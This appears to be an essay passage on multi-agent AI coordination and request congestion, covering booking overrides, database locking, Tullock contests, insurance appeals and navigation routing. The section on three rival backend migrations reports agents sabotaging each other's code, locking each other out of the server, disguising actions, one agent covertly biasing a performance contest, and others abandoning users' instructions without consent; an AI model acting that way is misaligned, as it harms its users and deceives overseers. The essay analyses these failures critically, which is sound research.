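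The group bookings produced the most direct clashes. In one scenario, four colleagues share a meal budget of $92. Darius has coeliac disease, and the restaurant's certified gluten-free dishes are expensive, so he asks for two plain side dishes to leave more money for the others. With those sides, the group's order comes to $91.90. If another assistant adds a full dinner for Darius because it decides he deserves one, it overrides his request and leaves too little for somebody else.

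Paliskara and colleagues counted an *override* whenever an assistant changed the order or booking in a way that violated such a request. Overrides happened in 65–77% of episodes, depending on the model. There were usually only a few, but one group of Sonnet 5 assistants made 519 in a single episode.

In 94–99% of the episodes that ended in an order or booking, an assistant had passed the request to the one that completed the purchase. But the buying assistant had seen the message in only 47–67% of cases, because it could check out before reading its new messages. Groups honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the buying assistant had seen it, and 19–36% of the time when it had not.

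Assistants also made unsupported claims about other people. For example, an assistant might report that a colleague is happy with a salad when it has no information about what the colleague wants. At least one such claim appeared in 58% of episodes with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. The researchers used Opus 5 to identify these claims for both models and did not check its results against human judgements, so the exact rates are uncertain. They also did not establish that the unsupported claims or the overrides caused the poor results.

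### Different fixes for different failures

In the computing-budget scenarios, adding a team leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others, raised the score at every team size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. That comparison is a little unfair to the coordinator, because its instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone", which did not encourage it to give one researcher nothing.

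In the hardest merge-queue scenario, where four programmers shared one test machine, the separate assistants achieved 65% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. Adding a leader without guidance reduced these figures to 38% and 44%. With the release manager's order of priority and no leader, Opus 5's assistants reached 97%. Sonnet 5's reached only 67% until the researchers also told the programmer at the bottom of the list to drop out, which raised the figure to 95%. The tests of the priority list used only about five episodes per scenario, so small differences between them mean little.

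The most effective set of instructions for the clinic told each assistant to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, success rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than either model's coordinator achieved, but the coordinators did not receive these instructions and might have improved too.

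The researchers reran failed group-booking episodes. When rerun with no changes, the episodes honoured the request 46% of the time with Opus 5 and 30% with Sonnet 5, because outcomes vary from run to run. Letting only a designated leader check out made no real difference. A software check that blocked the purchase until the buying assistant had read its messages raised the figures to 73% and 62%.

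Written house rules were less effective than the software check. The rules, included in the assistants' instructions, prohibited them from changing another person's items without permission from that person's assistant. In a new set of episodes, groups with these rules honoured more requests, but overrides still occurred in 73% of episodes with Opus 5 and 58% with Sonnet 5. Assistants made more than 90% of the prohibited changes before the other person's assistant had sent any message.

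### Three migrations of one backend

A reasonable compromise exists in the MAMUBench scenarios, but not in Anthropic's experiment with three rival rewrites. Each of three copies of a model had to move the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) from Python to a different language. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, shut one another out of the server and disguised what they were doing. The researchers sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended: by *force*, when one agent locked the others out; by *passivity*, when all but one agent gave up; by *truce*, when all three agreed on a resolution; or with the conflict unsettled.

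Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached some resolution within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene.

The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before negotiating, and Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating. They can also take forceful action sooner. Conflict was likely because the agents had broad control of the server and instructions that could not all be carried out. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often such fights occur in ordinary work, but they show what agents may do when nothing prevents them from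 attacking each other's work.

### When an agent gives up its user's instructions

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents ended the conflict with a contest. They compared the performance of the three versions and agreed that the winner would keep the codebase. The agent working in the Rust language looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won. The agents for Go and TypeScript handed over the codebase and abandoned what their users had asked for. A commentary on the experiment asks in its title, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026)

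The backend could run in only one of the languages, so two of the three users were bound to lose something. Ending the sabotage was good judgement, since an instruction to migrate a program does not include permission to wreck a colleague's work. Conceding the codebase was a separate decision, and the agent based it on a test that the user who wanted Go had never seen, rather than on that user's reasons. The user may have chosen Go because the whole team knows it, in which case a small gain in speed is irrelevant.

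The losing agents had some reason to honour the result, because a contest is useless if the losing side ignores it, and agents that keep their promises can settle disputes that others can't. If all three users work for one company, their employer would probably prefer a working backend in any language to four hours of sabotage. But an agent can promise only what its user has authorised it to give away. A lawyer may negotiate a settlement but needs the client's consent to accept it, and the same standard seems right here. The Go agent should have stopped fighting, kept its version and asked its user whether to accept the result. By conceding for good without asking, it failed in its duty to that user, even if the user would have agreed.

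The case is clearer between competitors. If Alder's and Birch's assistants held a contest for the six o'clock slot and Alder's lost, Alder would suffer the delay and might never learn that its assistant had agreed to a contest. The Rust agent was loyal to its own user, but it also tried to bias the test, which gives other agents a good reason to refuse the next test.

### What locks, leases and transactions can do

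Database engineers have standard tools for many of these problems. A *lock* gives one party exclusive use of a record until that party finishes. If the shipper's assistant locks the pallet order before reading it, the warehouse's assistant has to wait, then reads 25 and writes 21, so neither update is lost. However, an assistant may think for several minutes while it holds a lock, and if it crashes, everyone else may wait indefinitely.

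A *lease* is a lock that expires. In the clinic scenarios, an assistant could hold a free appointment for 15 minutes before the system released it. The length of a lease is a compromise. If Alder's assistant has a 15-minute lease on a dock slot but needs 20 minutes to get the dispatcher's approval, the slot may go to Birch. The booking system must then reject Alder's late confirmation, or both carriers will send a truck. A lease also doesn't stop an assistant from holding more slots than it needs and renewing them. This can produce a flood of requests that take little effort to make, which is a separate problem.

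A *transaction* groups several steps so that they either all take effect or none do. The strictest kind, called *serializable*, also guarantees an outcome the parties could have reached by working one at a time, which would have prevented the faulty trial copy. A system can achieve this by locking everything a party reads or changes until that party finishes. Alternatively, it can let everyone work freely, check at the end whether anything a party relied on has changed, and make that party start again if it has.

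Locking and restarting after a conflict both work well when a transaction takes milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues tested them on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources. Without any coordination, agents produced a correct result in only 13% of trials. Locking was barely faster than running the agents one after another, and it caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Restarting after a conflict was slower than running them one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Some actions, such as sending a truck out of the depot, are also hard to undo.

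*CoAgent*, Lyu and colleagues' system, instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides which steps to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and nearly as accurate. It depends on the agents' judgement, but even a cheap model misjudged only 5% of notifications in the tests. Competing carriers would add a different risk, because Alder's assistant might dismiss Birch's change as irrelevant when doing so benefits Alder.

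### Why these tools do not choose a winner

With a perfect transaction system, each of the three migration agents would have finished its work without interference, and the backend would have ended up in the language of whichever agent went last. All six possible orders are correct under serializability. At the terminal, where a booked slot stays booked, the first carrier to book would get it instead. *CoAgent* fixes the order when the agents start, so someone still has to decide who goes first. These tools can ensure that the outcome matches some sequential order, but they can't determine which order is fair or useful.

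A leader needs a basis for making that choice. The release manager's list gave the programmers' assistants one. In the computing-budget scenarios, the researchers had assigned each job a value, so they could score Nadia's launch evidence above Rosa's experiment. Within one company, a manager can set such priorities and settle disputes that the assistants escalate. Alder and Birch have no common manager. They would have to agree on a neutral mediator or accept the terminal operator's ranking before a leader could rank their trucks, and the operator earns fees from the result.

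## Queues and reviewers swamped by cheap requests

Someone has to read the carriers' requests before the terminal operator can rank them. Asking for a slot used to take a phone call or a page of justification, and that effort kept the number of requests down. An assistant can write the page in seconds and then write a thousand more, but where a person makes the decision, reading each request still takes about as long as before. A large number of requests depletes the receiver's attention, much as the assistants in the computing-budget scenarios depleted a shared budget.

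Attention is already scarce in offices with many agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Those employees can give their own agents less to do, but a warehouse or an insurer has no such control over other people's assistants.

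### A contest for one dock slot

Economists model this kind of competition as a *Tullock contest*, after Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Each competitor spends money to win a prize, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

Suppose a fourth carrier, Dogwood, joins Alder, Birch and Cedar, and all four want the last dock slot of the day, which is worth $400 to each. The operator checks that every request is valid and then draws one at random, so a carrier that sends a tenth of the requests has a one-in-ten chance of getting the slot.

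If Alder spends *x* dollars on requests and the other carriers spend *Y* in total, Alder's expected gain is 400*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. Spending one more dollar raises its expected winnings by about 400*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)², and Alder should keep spending until that increase falls to $1. When all four carriers spend the same amount, *Y* is 3*x*, so 1,200*x*/(16*x*²) = 1 and *x* is $75. Each carrier pays $75 for a one-in-four chance of $400 and gains $25 on average.

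The price of a request affects only how many requests $75 will buy, and this calculation doesn't use it. The last column is based on a clerk taking ten seconds to check each request.

| Cost of one request | Requests per carrier | Each carrier's chance | Requests the operator receives | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 75 | 1 in 4 | 300 | 50 minutes |
| 10 cents | 750 | 1 in 4 | 3,000 | 8 hours |
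| 1 cent | 7,500 | 1 in 4 | 30,000 | 83 hours |

Cheaper requests leave the carriers exactly where they were, and the whole of the extra cost falls on the operator.

The carriers will still buy the assistants. If only Alder has one, and so pays a cent per request while the others pay a dollar, then in equilibrium Alder sends about 395 requests and each of the others sends one or two. Alder wins 99% of the time and spends less than $4. Once the others have assistants too, Alder's chance of winning falls back to one in four.

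### What agents do in a crowded queue

Anthropic's researchers had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so the figures show how many requests were wasted but not how much work was lost.

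Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on better habits, but says this would depend on their instructions and on how cooperative the underlying model is. Rival carriers would find such an agreement hard to keep. If all four promised to send one request each, a carrier that secretly sent a second would spend an extra cent to raise its chance from 25% to 40%, a gain worth $60.

Agents can also overload a system when each may send only one request at a time. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents decided each round whether to request a unit of a resource with only one or two available. If too many asked, the system overloaded and no agent got anything. An agent scored a point for asking when there was room or for holding back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. The agents knew the capacity and the recent demand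 but couldn't talk to each other. The game is a version of the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur named after a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded.

With four agents and two units, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. Agents that flipped coins would have done so in 31.25%.

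Flipping a coin is a demanding standard, though, because the researchers told the agents to maximise their own scores. If the other three flip coins, an agent that always asks gets a unit half the time, while one that also flips gets a unit only a quarter of the time. In the equilibrium where all four use the same strategy, each asks about 65% of the time and the system overloads in 57% of rounds. So the smaller models did about as badly as we would expect of self-interested players, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson warn that the two sets of runs may also have differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in the randomness added to their choices, so model size may not be the cause. All these models are more than a year old.

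With three agents and one unit, groups overloaded the system in 25% of rounds when every prompt described a cautious agent and in 89% when every prompt described an optimist. The optimists seem to have overloaded it simply because they asked too often. Mori and Johnson blame overload mainly on agents that reason alike and so act together. That would make overload worse, but the agents' choices in these groups were nearly uncorrelated from round to round.

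Across all the runs, nearly half the agents asked for a unit in about 85% of rounds and seldom got one. Another quarter asked in only 20% of rounds, and their longest wait averaged 73.5 rounds. A truck that never gets a slot is as useless as one that has broken down, but an operator that watches only for overload would never notice this second group.

Johnson (2026, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*) ran a follow-up with seven very small models and found that the result depends on how scarce the resource is. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, a varied group that learned from experience overloaded the system more often than agents that asked at random, but the varied group did better when there was more room. The comparison favours the random agents, though, because Johnson set them to ask at exactly the rate the capacity allowed,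 while the others didn't know the capacity.

### Appeals against health insurers

In US health care, both the senders and the receivers of requests now use AI. Many insurance plans require *prior authorisation*, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. In a 2025 survey by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, 84% of 93 health insurers used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. Among those selling individual major medical policies, 68% were using it, or exploring its use, to approve prior authorisations. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) describes insurers' use of AI shifting from processing claims after treatment to deciding which treatments to approve.

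Patients, like insurers, have begun to use AI. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents it as a way for patients to fight back. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI scan. If a California regulator has already overturned a denial on those grounds, the AI can reuse the regulator's wording in the patient's appeal.

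The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. KFF, a health policy research group, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded.

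So far these figures, which all predate the newest tools, don't show a surge in requests. Insurers handled 49.8 million requests in 2023, and Becker's Payer Issues' *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024* notes that requests per member fell from 1.8 to 1.7, so the growth came from larger membership. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, according to KFF, and 11.7% in 2023, but the share slipped in 2024. The figures also don't show AI driving up denials. The American Hospital Association's summary, *MA insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization determinations in 2023* (2025), puts the denial rate at 7.4% in 2022 and 6.4% in 2023, so the rise to 7.7% in 2024 doesn't continue an earlier trend.

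The talk of an arms race therefore goes well beyond what has been measured. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) uses the phrase for hospitals that bill with AI and insurers that review the bills with AI, but treats the effect on total spending as an open question. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of doctors worried that insurers' AI was increasing denials, and a lawsuit that accuses UnitedHealthcare of wrongly denying care to elderly patients. This evidence consists of opinions and an allegation. Better evidence may come from the federal agency that runs Medicare, which is piloting the collection of more detailed data from insurers and, KFF reports, expects to require it from all plans in 2027.

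The 2024 figures imply about 470,000 appeals. An assistant that appealed every denial would have filed 4.1 million, nearly nine times as many. Unlike booking a dock slot, though, approving one patient's scan doesn't take away another's, and an appeal can correct a mistake. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the 80.7% success rate won't hold for the rest. But if even a third of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong, appeals could have corrected about 1.2 million mistakes. Insurers could also reduce the number of appeals they have to review by denying fewer valid requests.

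### Job applications that employers no longer trust

There is direct evidence of harm in job applications. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action that takes effort can serve as a *signal* of ability if able people can do it with less effort than others. A carefully tailored application worked this way because, although anyone could write one, it was worth the trouble mainly for people who understood the job.

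Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, tailoring an application better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. By 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15. Before ChatGPT, more tailored applications also tended to have taken longer to write, but among those written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time.

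Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that the number employers seriously considered rose only from 12 to 17. Each application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level, while the share of jobs that employers filled hardly changed. This is close to what the contest model predicts when many more requests compete for the same prizes.

AI may not explain the whole increase. The site's AI tool wrote only 14% of the later applications, although Galdin and Silbert could not see who used ChatGPT outside the site. The number of workers applying also rose, from 92,000 to 134,000, and some of them would have applied anyway.

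The most quoted results come from a simulation in which Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers lost 4% of their gains from the market, and employers lost nothing. The simulation assumes that applications convey no information. Employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailored applications, so the real effect on hiring was probably smaller.

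Later work also finds that the signal has weakened, but the consequences are less clear. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that matter little. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that applicants' access to AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. It might reduce them by helping able people who write badly.

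### Who pays for each remedy

A *fee* raises the cost of each request, which reduces the number of requests but not the carriers' total spending. Suppose ten seconds of the clerk's time costs the operator 10 cents, and the operator charges that for each request. Each carrier then sends about 680 requests instead of 7,500. The fee covers the clerk's time, but the carriers still spend $300 in total competing for a slot worth $400. A fee of $75 would reduce this to one request each, but the operator would collect the $300, leaving it little incentive to build a second dock. Fees also fall hardest on people with little money, such as an unemployed programmer who has to send 60 applications.

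A refundable *deposit* is gentler where requests succeed on their merits. If insurers took $50 for each appeal and returned it when the appeal succeeded, the average Medicare Advantage appeal in 2024 would have cost less than $10, while one with a 1% chance of success would have an expected cost of $49.50. But some patients with mounting bills can't spare $50. Making the insurer pay for each denial it has to reverse would be fairer, since the insurer made the mistake. A deposit achieves much less at the dock, because three of the four carriers must lose, and forfeit it, however good their requests are.

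A *quota* of one request per carrier does better than either at the dock. Each carrier still has one chance in four, but it keeps its $75, and the clerk checks four requests. The quota hurts those with good reason to ask often, such as a carrier with 50 trucks or a chronically ill patient with many denials to appeal. The operator also has to know who is asking. If Alder can register ten subsidiaries, carriers will compete by adding registrations instead of requests.

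With a quota in place, the draw becomes a *lottery*, which gives every carrier the same chance, however badly it needs the slot. Suppose the slot is worth $400 to Alder, whose truck is carrying fish, and $100 to each of the other three carriers. In a lottery, Alder wins 25% of the time and the slot produces an average of $175 in value. In the contest, Alder sends more requests and wins 77% of the time. The contest still produces about $238 after subtracting what the carriers spend on requests. If each request costs a dollar, the clerk's time to check them reduces that by only about $9. If each costs a cent, the operator has to check about 9,200 requests at a cost of $923, and the lottery is much better. An auction could identify the urgent load without generating so many requests.

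Mori and Johnson recommend a different kind of lottery, in which each agent asks at random, at a rate that matches the capacity. But an agent that always asks does better at the expense of those that hold back, so the operator would have to run the lottery itself.

*Verified effort* would make requests take work again, for example by requiring a live interview or a short supervised test. This could work for job applications, because a proposal once took only a little effort to be informative. Before ChatGPT, workers on Freelancer.com spent an average of about a minute and a half on each one. But the employer has to supervise the test, and every honest applicant has to take it, including those whose disability or second job makes it hardest to find the time. Effort is a worse guide to need in health care. Prior authorisation already makes doctors work for each approval, and InsuranceNewsNet's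 *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* cites a survey in which 93% of doctors said it delayed necessary care. Making appeals laborious again would mostly stop patients who are too ill to fill in the forms.

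## Why good route advice can slow everyone down

Most public roads are open to every vehicle that turns up, whereas a terminal operator can refuse a request for a dock slot and an airport can allocate its runway slots months in advance. Each driver chooses a route separately, usually with a navigation assistant. One more car on a busy road delays the cars behind it, and that delay is an externality.

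### Who uses the road and what they can see

| Role | What it wants | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's navigation assistant | The quickest trip for that driver | Live speeds from other users, past traffic |
| Freight fleet | On-time deliveries at the lowest total cost | Its own trucks, loads and dock bookings |
| Ride service | Many paid trips, short waits for passengers | Its own cars and passengers' requests |
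| Emergency service | The fastest response to each call | Calls and its own vehicles |
| Residents | Quiet, safe streets | The traffic outside their homes |
| City traffic managers | Steady flow and few accidents across the network | Road sensors, signals, planned roadworks |

A large navigation app often has the best data on current traffic, because its users' phones report how fast they are moving. Google Maps combines this live data with historical data from governments, according to *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* (Wang, 2026). The city's managers know about next week's roadworks but not where each driver is going. Residents have the least influence, since no assistant acts for them when an app picks a route past their homes.

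Planners used to guide drivers towards preferred routes through street design. Planetizen (2018), a planning news site, describes how commuters with apps, ride-service drivers and truckers with routing software can now bypass that guidance and act more selfishly.

### Two roads and the price of anarchy

The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic problem in 1920. Suppose 1,000 cars drive to the terminal each morning by one of two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 0.06 minutes for each car that uses it, so it takes 60 minutes if all 1,000 cars take it and less otherwise. The narrow road is never slower, so every navigation assistant recommends it, and every trip takes 60 minutes.

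If *x* cars took the narrow road, the total time would be 0.06*x*² + 60(1,000 − *x*), which is lowest when *x* is 500. Half the drivers would then need 30 minutes and the other half 60, for an average of 45. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost when each party optimises for itself, divided by the lowest total cost possible. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that 4/3 is the worst-case ratio for any network with linear delays, where each road takes a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. With such delays, the ratio for a city with thousands of junctions can be no higher than for Pigou's two roads.

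Real roads tend to slow down more sharply as they fill, which can make the loss larger. Engineers often use a formula in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If the narrow road behaved like this and still took 60 minutes when full, the best plan would put 669 cars on it. The average trip would take about 28 minutes, and the price of anarchy would be about 2.15.

### A free road that adds 15 minutes

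The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can slow everyone down. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) explains the paradox with 4,000 cars and two routes. The northern route starts on a narrow road and continues on a motorway. The narrow road takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* cars use it, and the motorway always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same kinds of road in reverse order. The cars split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

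The city then opens a free link between the midpoints of the two routes, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now take the northern narrow road, cross over and finish on the southern narrow road. The first driver to try this needs only about 40 minutes. Others follow, and eventually all 4,000 cars use both narrow roads. Each of these roads then takes 40 minutes, and the trip takes 80. No driver can save time by changing route alone, because taking a motorway instead of either narrow road would make the trip 85 minutes.

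Nagurney (2020) notes that the paradox occurs only when drivers choose their routes independently. A controller who could direct every car would send 500 over the link and split the rest between the two original routes, for an average of 64.7 minutes. Closing the link would be almost as good, bringing everyone back to 65 minutes.

### When more information hurts

Telling drivers about a road can have the same effect as building one. Suppose the link has always existed as a lane through a housing estate, but only one navigation app's users know about it. The other drivers split evenly between the two ordinary routes.

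| Cars using the app | Users' trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

The first 500 users gain more than the other drivers lose. Beyond 2,500 users, even the people with the app are worse off than when nobody had it. But however many people use the app, a driver with it arrives at least five minutes sooner than one without it, so nobody has a reason to delete it.

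*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) models groups of drivers who each know some of the roads and take the quickest route they know. When a group learns about more roads, its trips can become longer. The paper identifies the road networks where this cannot happen.

This kind of slowdown cannot occur if the network is a chain of sections and every route through a section includes a stretch of road that no other route uses. In any other network, some set of delays will produce it. The link in Braess's example breaks the condition because a driver could also cross it the other way, from one motorway to the other. That route would be foolish, but it still counts, and it shares every stretch with some other route.

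Few real networks meet the condition, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. The theorem doesn't show how often real delays cause it. They also prove that unequal information doesn't change the worst case, so with linear delays the price of anarchy still cannot exceed 4/3.

### The same tip for everyone

The calculations so far assume that traffic settles into an equilibrium, but identical advice can prevent this. Suppose 1,000 cars choose between two equal roads, and each road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. With an even split, both roads take 30 minutes. One morning 600 cars take the north road, so it takes 32 minutes and the south road takes 28. If an app then sends all 1,000 drivers south, the south road takes 40 minutes and the north road is empty, so the next update sends everyone north.

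If only 100 cars followed the app and the rest split evenly, the two roads would take 31 and 29 minutes, which hardly matters. The swings grow with the share of drivers who get the same advice. Real apps reduce them by updating often and forecasting traffic, and it also helps that drivers don't all set out at once. Assistants that share a model can act alike even without common advice, which is also a problem in supply chains and financial markets.

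Warning the assistants about crowding may not help. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents repeatedly chose between roads. When the researchers replaced plain traffic figures with an advisory that recommended the emptier road but warned about crowding, no agent took that road in the next round, and the average trip took 100 minutes. Trips still averaged 91–96 minutes in later rounds. When the researchers switched from the advisory to plain figures, nearly every agent moved to the empty road at the same time, but the swings between roads then shrank and trips settled at 67–74 minutes.

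### When one assistant steers many cars

A provider with many users has an advantage over a single driver because it can predict the jam its own advice will cause. In Pigou's example, suppose one provider steers 500 of the 1,000 cars and wants to minimize its users' average trip time. If it sends *y* of them down the narrow road with the 500 other cars, its users' total time is 0.06*y*(500 + *y*) + 60(500 − *y*) minutes, which is lowest when *y* is 250. The narrow road then takes 45 minutes, and the provider's users average 52.5 minutes instead of 60.

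The drivers it doesn't steer do even better, because they all take the narrow road, which takes 45 minutes. A freight company can still order half its trucks onto the wide road, but a phone app can only make suggestions. A user who discovers that the other road is 15 minutes quicker may ignore the next suggestion or install a rival app. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that today's services optimise each request separately because they can't make drivers comply or predict whether they will.

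### Agents that watch each other

An operator that doesn't control anyone's route may still decide how much the parties can see. For example, a city could publish the routes each freight company took yesterday. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested whether such openness helps groups of language-model agents.

Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played six games for 20 rounds each. The agents could not exchange messages. By default, each agent saw its own history and a short summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. They ran 1,080 episodes, varying the number of links from none to 90, which was enough for every agent to see every other's actions.

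Giving agents more links, which let them see more, helped or did no harm in the three games where their individual interests broadly matched the group's. In one of these, an agent could pay to try an unknown option, and the others could learn from its choice. More links hurt the group in the other three games, where the agents' interests conflicted. In one of these, agents could contribute to a common fund, and the group's score fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 with all 90, mainly because agents copied one another's low contributions.

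The game most like road traffic was a version of the El Farol bar problem. An agent earned 10 points for going to the bar if fewer than seven went, lost 2 if seven or more went, and earned 1 for staying at home. With later rounds counting slightly less, the group scored 192 with no links between agents, 196 with 25, 154 with 70 and 125 with 90. Agents tended to avoid what the agents they watched had just done, so more links made them move together more.

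All these scores are poor. By the same scoring, a group that always stayed at home would get 128, one that flipped coins would average about 510, and one that sent exactly six agents every time would get 821. The prompt's statement that going was "usually the better choice" probably contributed to them. Ilami and Heydari chose that wording because it made attendance swing, whereas other settings led the agents to stay at home.

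The score also depended on who watched whom. With 40 links, the group scored 163 when the links centred on a few well-connected agents, and 110 when they formed two tight clusters with little contact between them. Agents in the clusters may have reinforced each other's habits and missed what the whole group was doing. The study used one small model and one congestion game, so it is a reason to test before publishing everyone's routes, but not strong evidence that publishing them would cause jams.

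### What happens as more drivers use an app

Simulations with real maps show a pattern like the one in the Braess table. Cornacchia and colleagues modelled the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using route recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. They raised the share of cars following a service from 0% to 100%. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate drivers' imperfect knowledge.

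As a navigation service guided more of the cars in heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use rose slightly, then fell once the share of guided cars passed about 25–50%. When the service guided every car, the number of segments in use was 12–14% lower in Florence than with no service, 4–7% lower in Milan and 10–14% lower in Rome.

The effect on carbon dioxide emissions, which partly reflect congestion, varied more. In Rome, each service reduced emissions most when between 20% and 70% of cars followed it. At high adoption, four of the six services raised emissions above the level with no app, by as much as 9.1%. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19–22%. The cities may have differed because the services sent cars to main roads, which were already busy in Rome but had been fairly quiet in Milan.

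Competition between apps did little to spread traffic. Routes from different services overlapped by 76% on average, and mixing the services gave similar results. TomTom's fuel-saving routes had the same problem, since a route that saves fuel for one car can still jam when thousands take it.

*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics on a transportation network* (2024) reports another simulation, in which traffic flowed best when 30–60% of drivers followed live routing. Google's simulation of Salt Lake City, reported in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), was more favourable. It estimated that the app saved its users 6.5% of their travel time on average, and 12.5% when it changed their route. But the simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quieter. Cornacchia and colleagues also found mostly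 benefits in light traffic.

The most familiar complaint about navigation apps is that they send traffic down residential streets. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists the consequences as noise, pollution, worn-out roads, danger outside schools and jams that block access to hospitals. It cites press reports, which show that this happens but not how often. In the Italian simulations, traffic instead shifted to the highways and main roads that make up about 6% of the network. In Florence, these roads' share of emissions rose from 18% to 36%.

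Both accounts could be right. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for typical traffic and left out accidents and roadworks, when an app is probably most likely to send drivers down a side street. A few hundred extra cars can also ruin a quiet street without noticeably changing citywide totals.

### A trial in ten cities

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a Google test on real roads, in which Google Maps discouraged the use of about 100 congested road segments in each of ten large US cities. When a trip would have crossed one of these segments, the app favoured an alternative with a similar travel time and similar types of road. Over six months, the app alternated between days with this change and days with normal routing, so the researchers could compare each city with itself.

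The change raised speeds by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars. At the busiest times, the overall gain was 0.5%. These gains are small, but the change affected less than 2% of trips, and drivers who didn't use the app also benefited.

Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) describes the diversions less favorably than Google's summary does. The two accounts don't conflict, because a route can be longer in miles and take about the same time. However, Google's summary gives no separate figure for the diverted drivers, who are most likely to have ended up worse off.

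Google chose the segments and measured the results itself, and it names no city government as a partner. Google's *Driving a Sustainable Future* (2025) describes its work with cities elsewhere, including traffic-signal tools and alternative route suggestions in Brazil, where it works with cities including Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. No controlled trial seems to have tested routes that a city and an app chose together.

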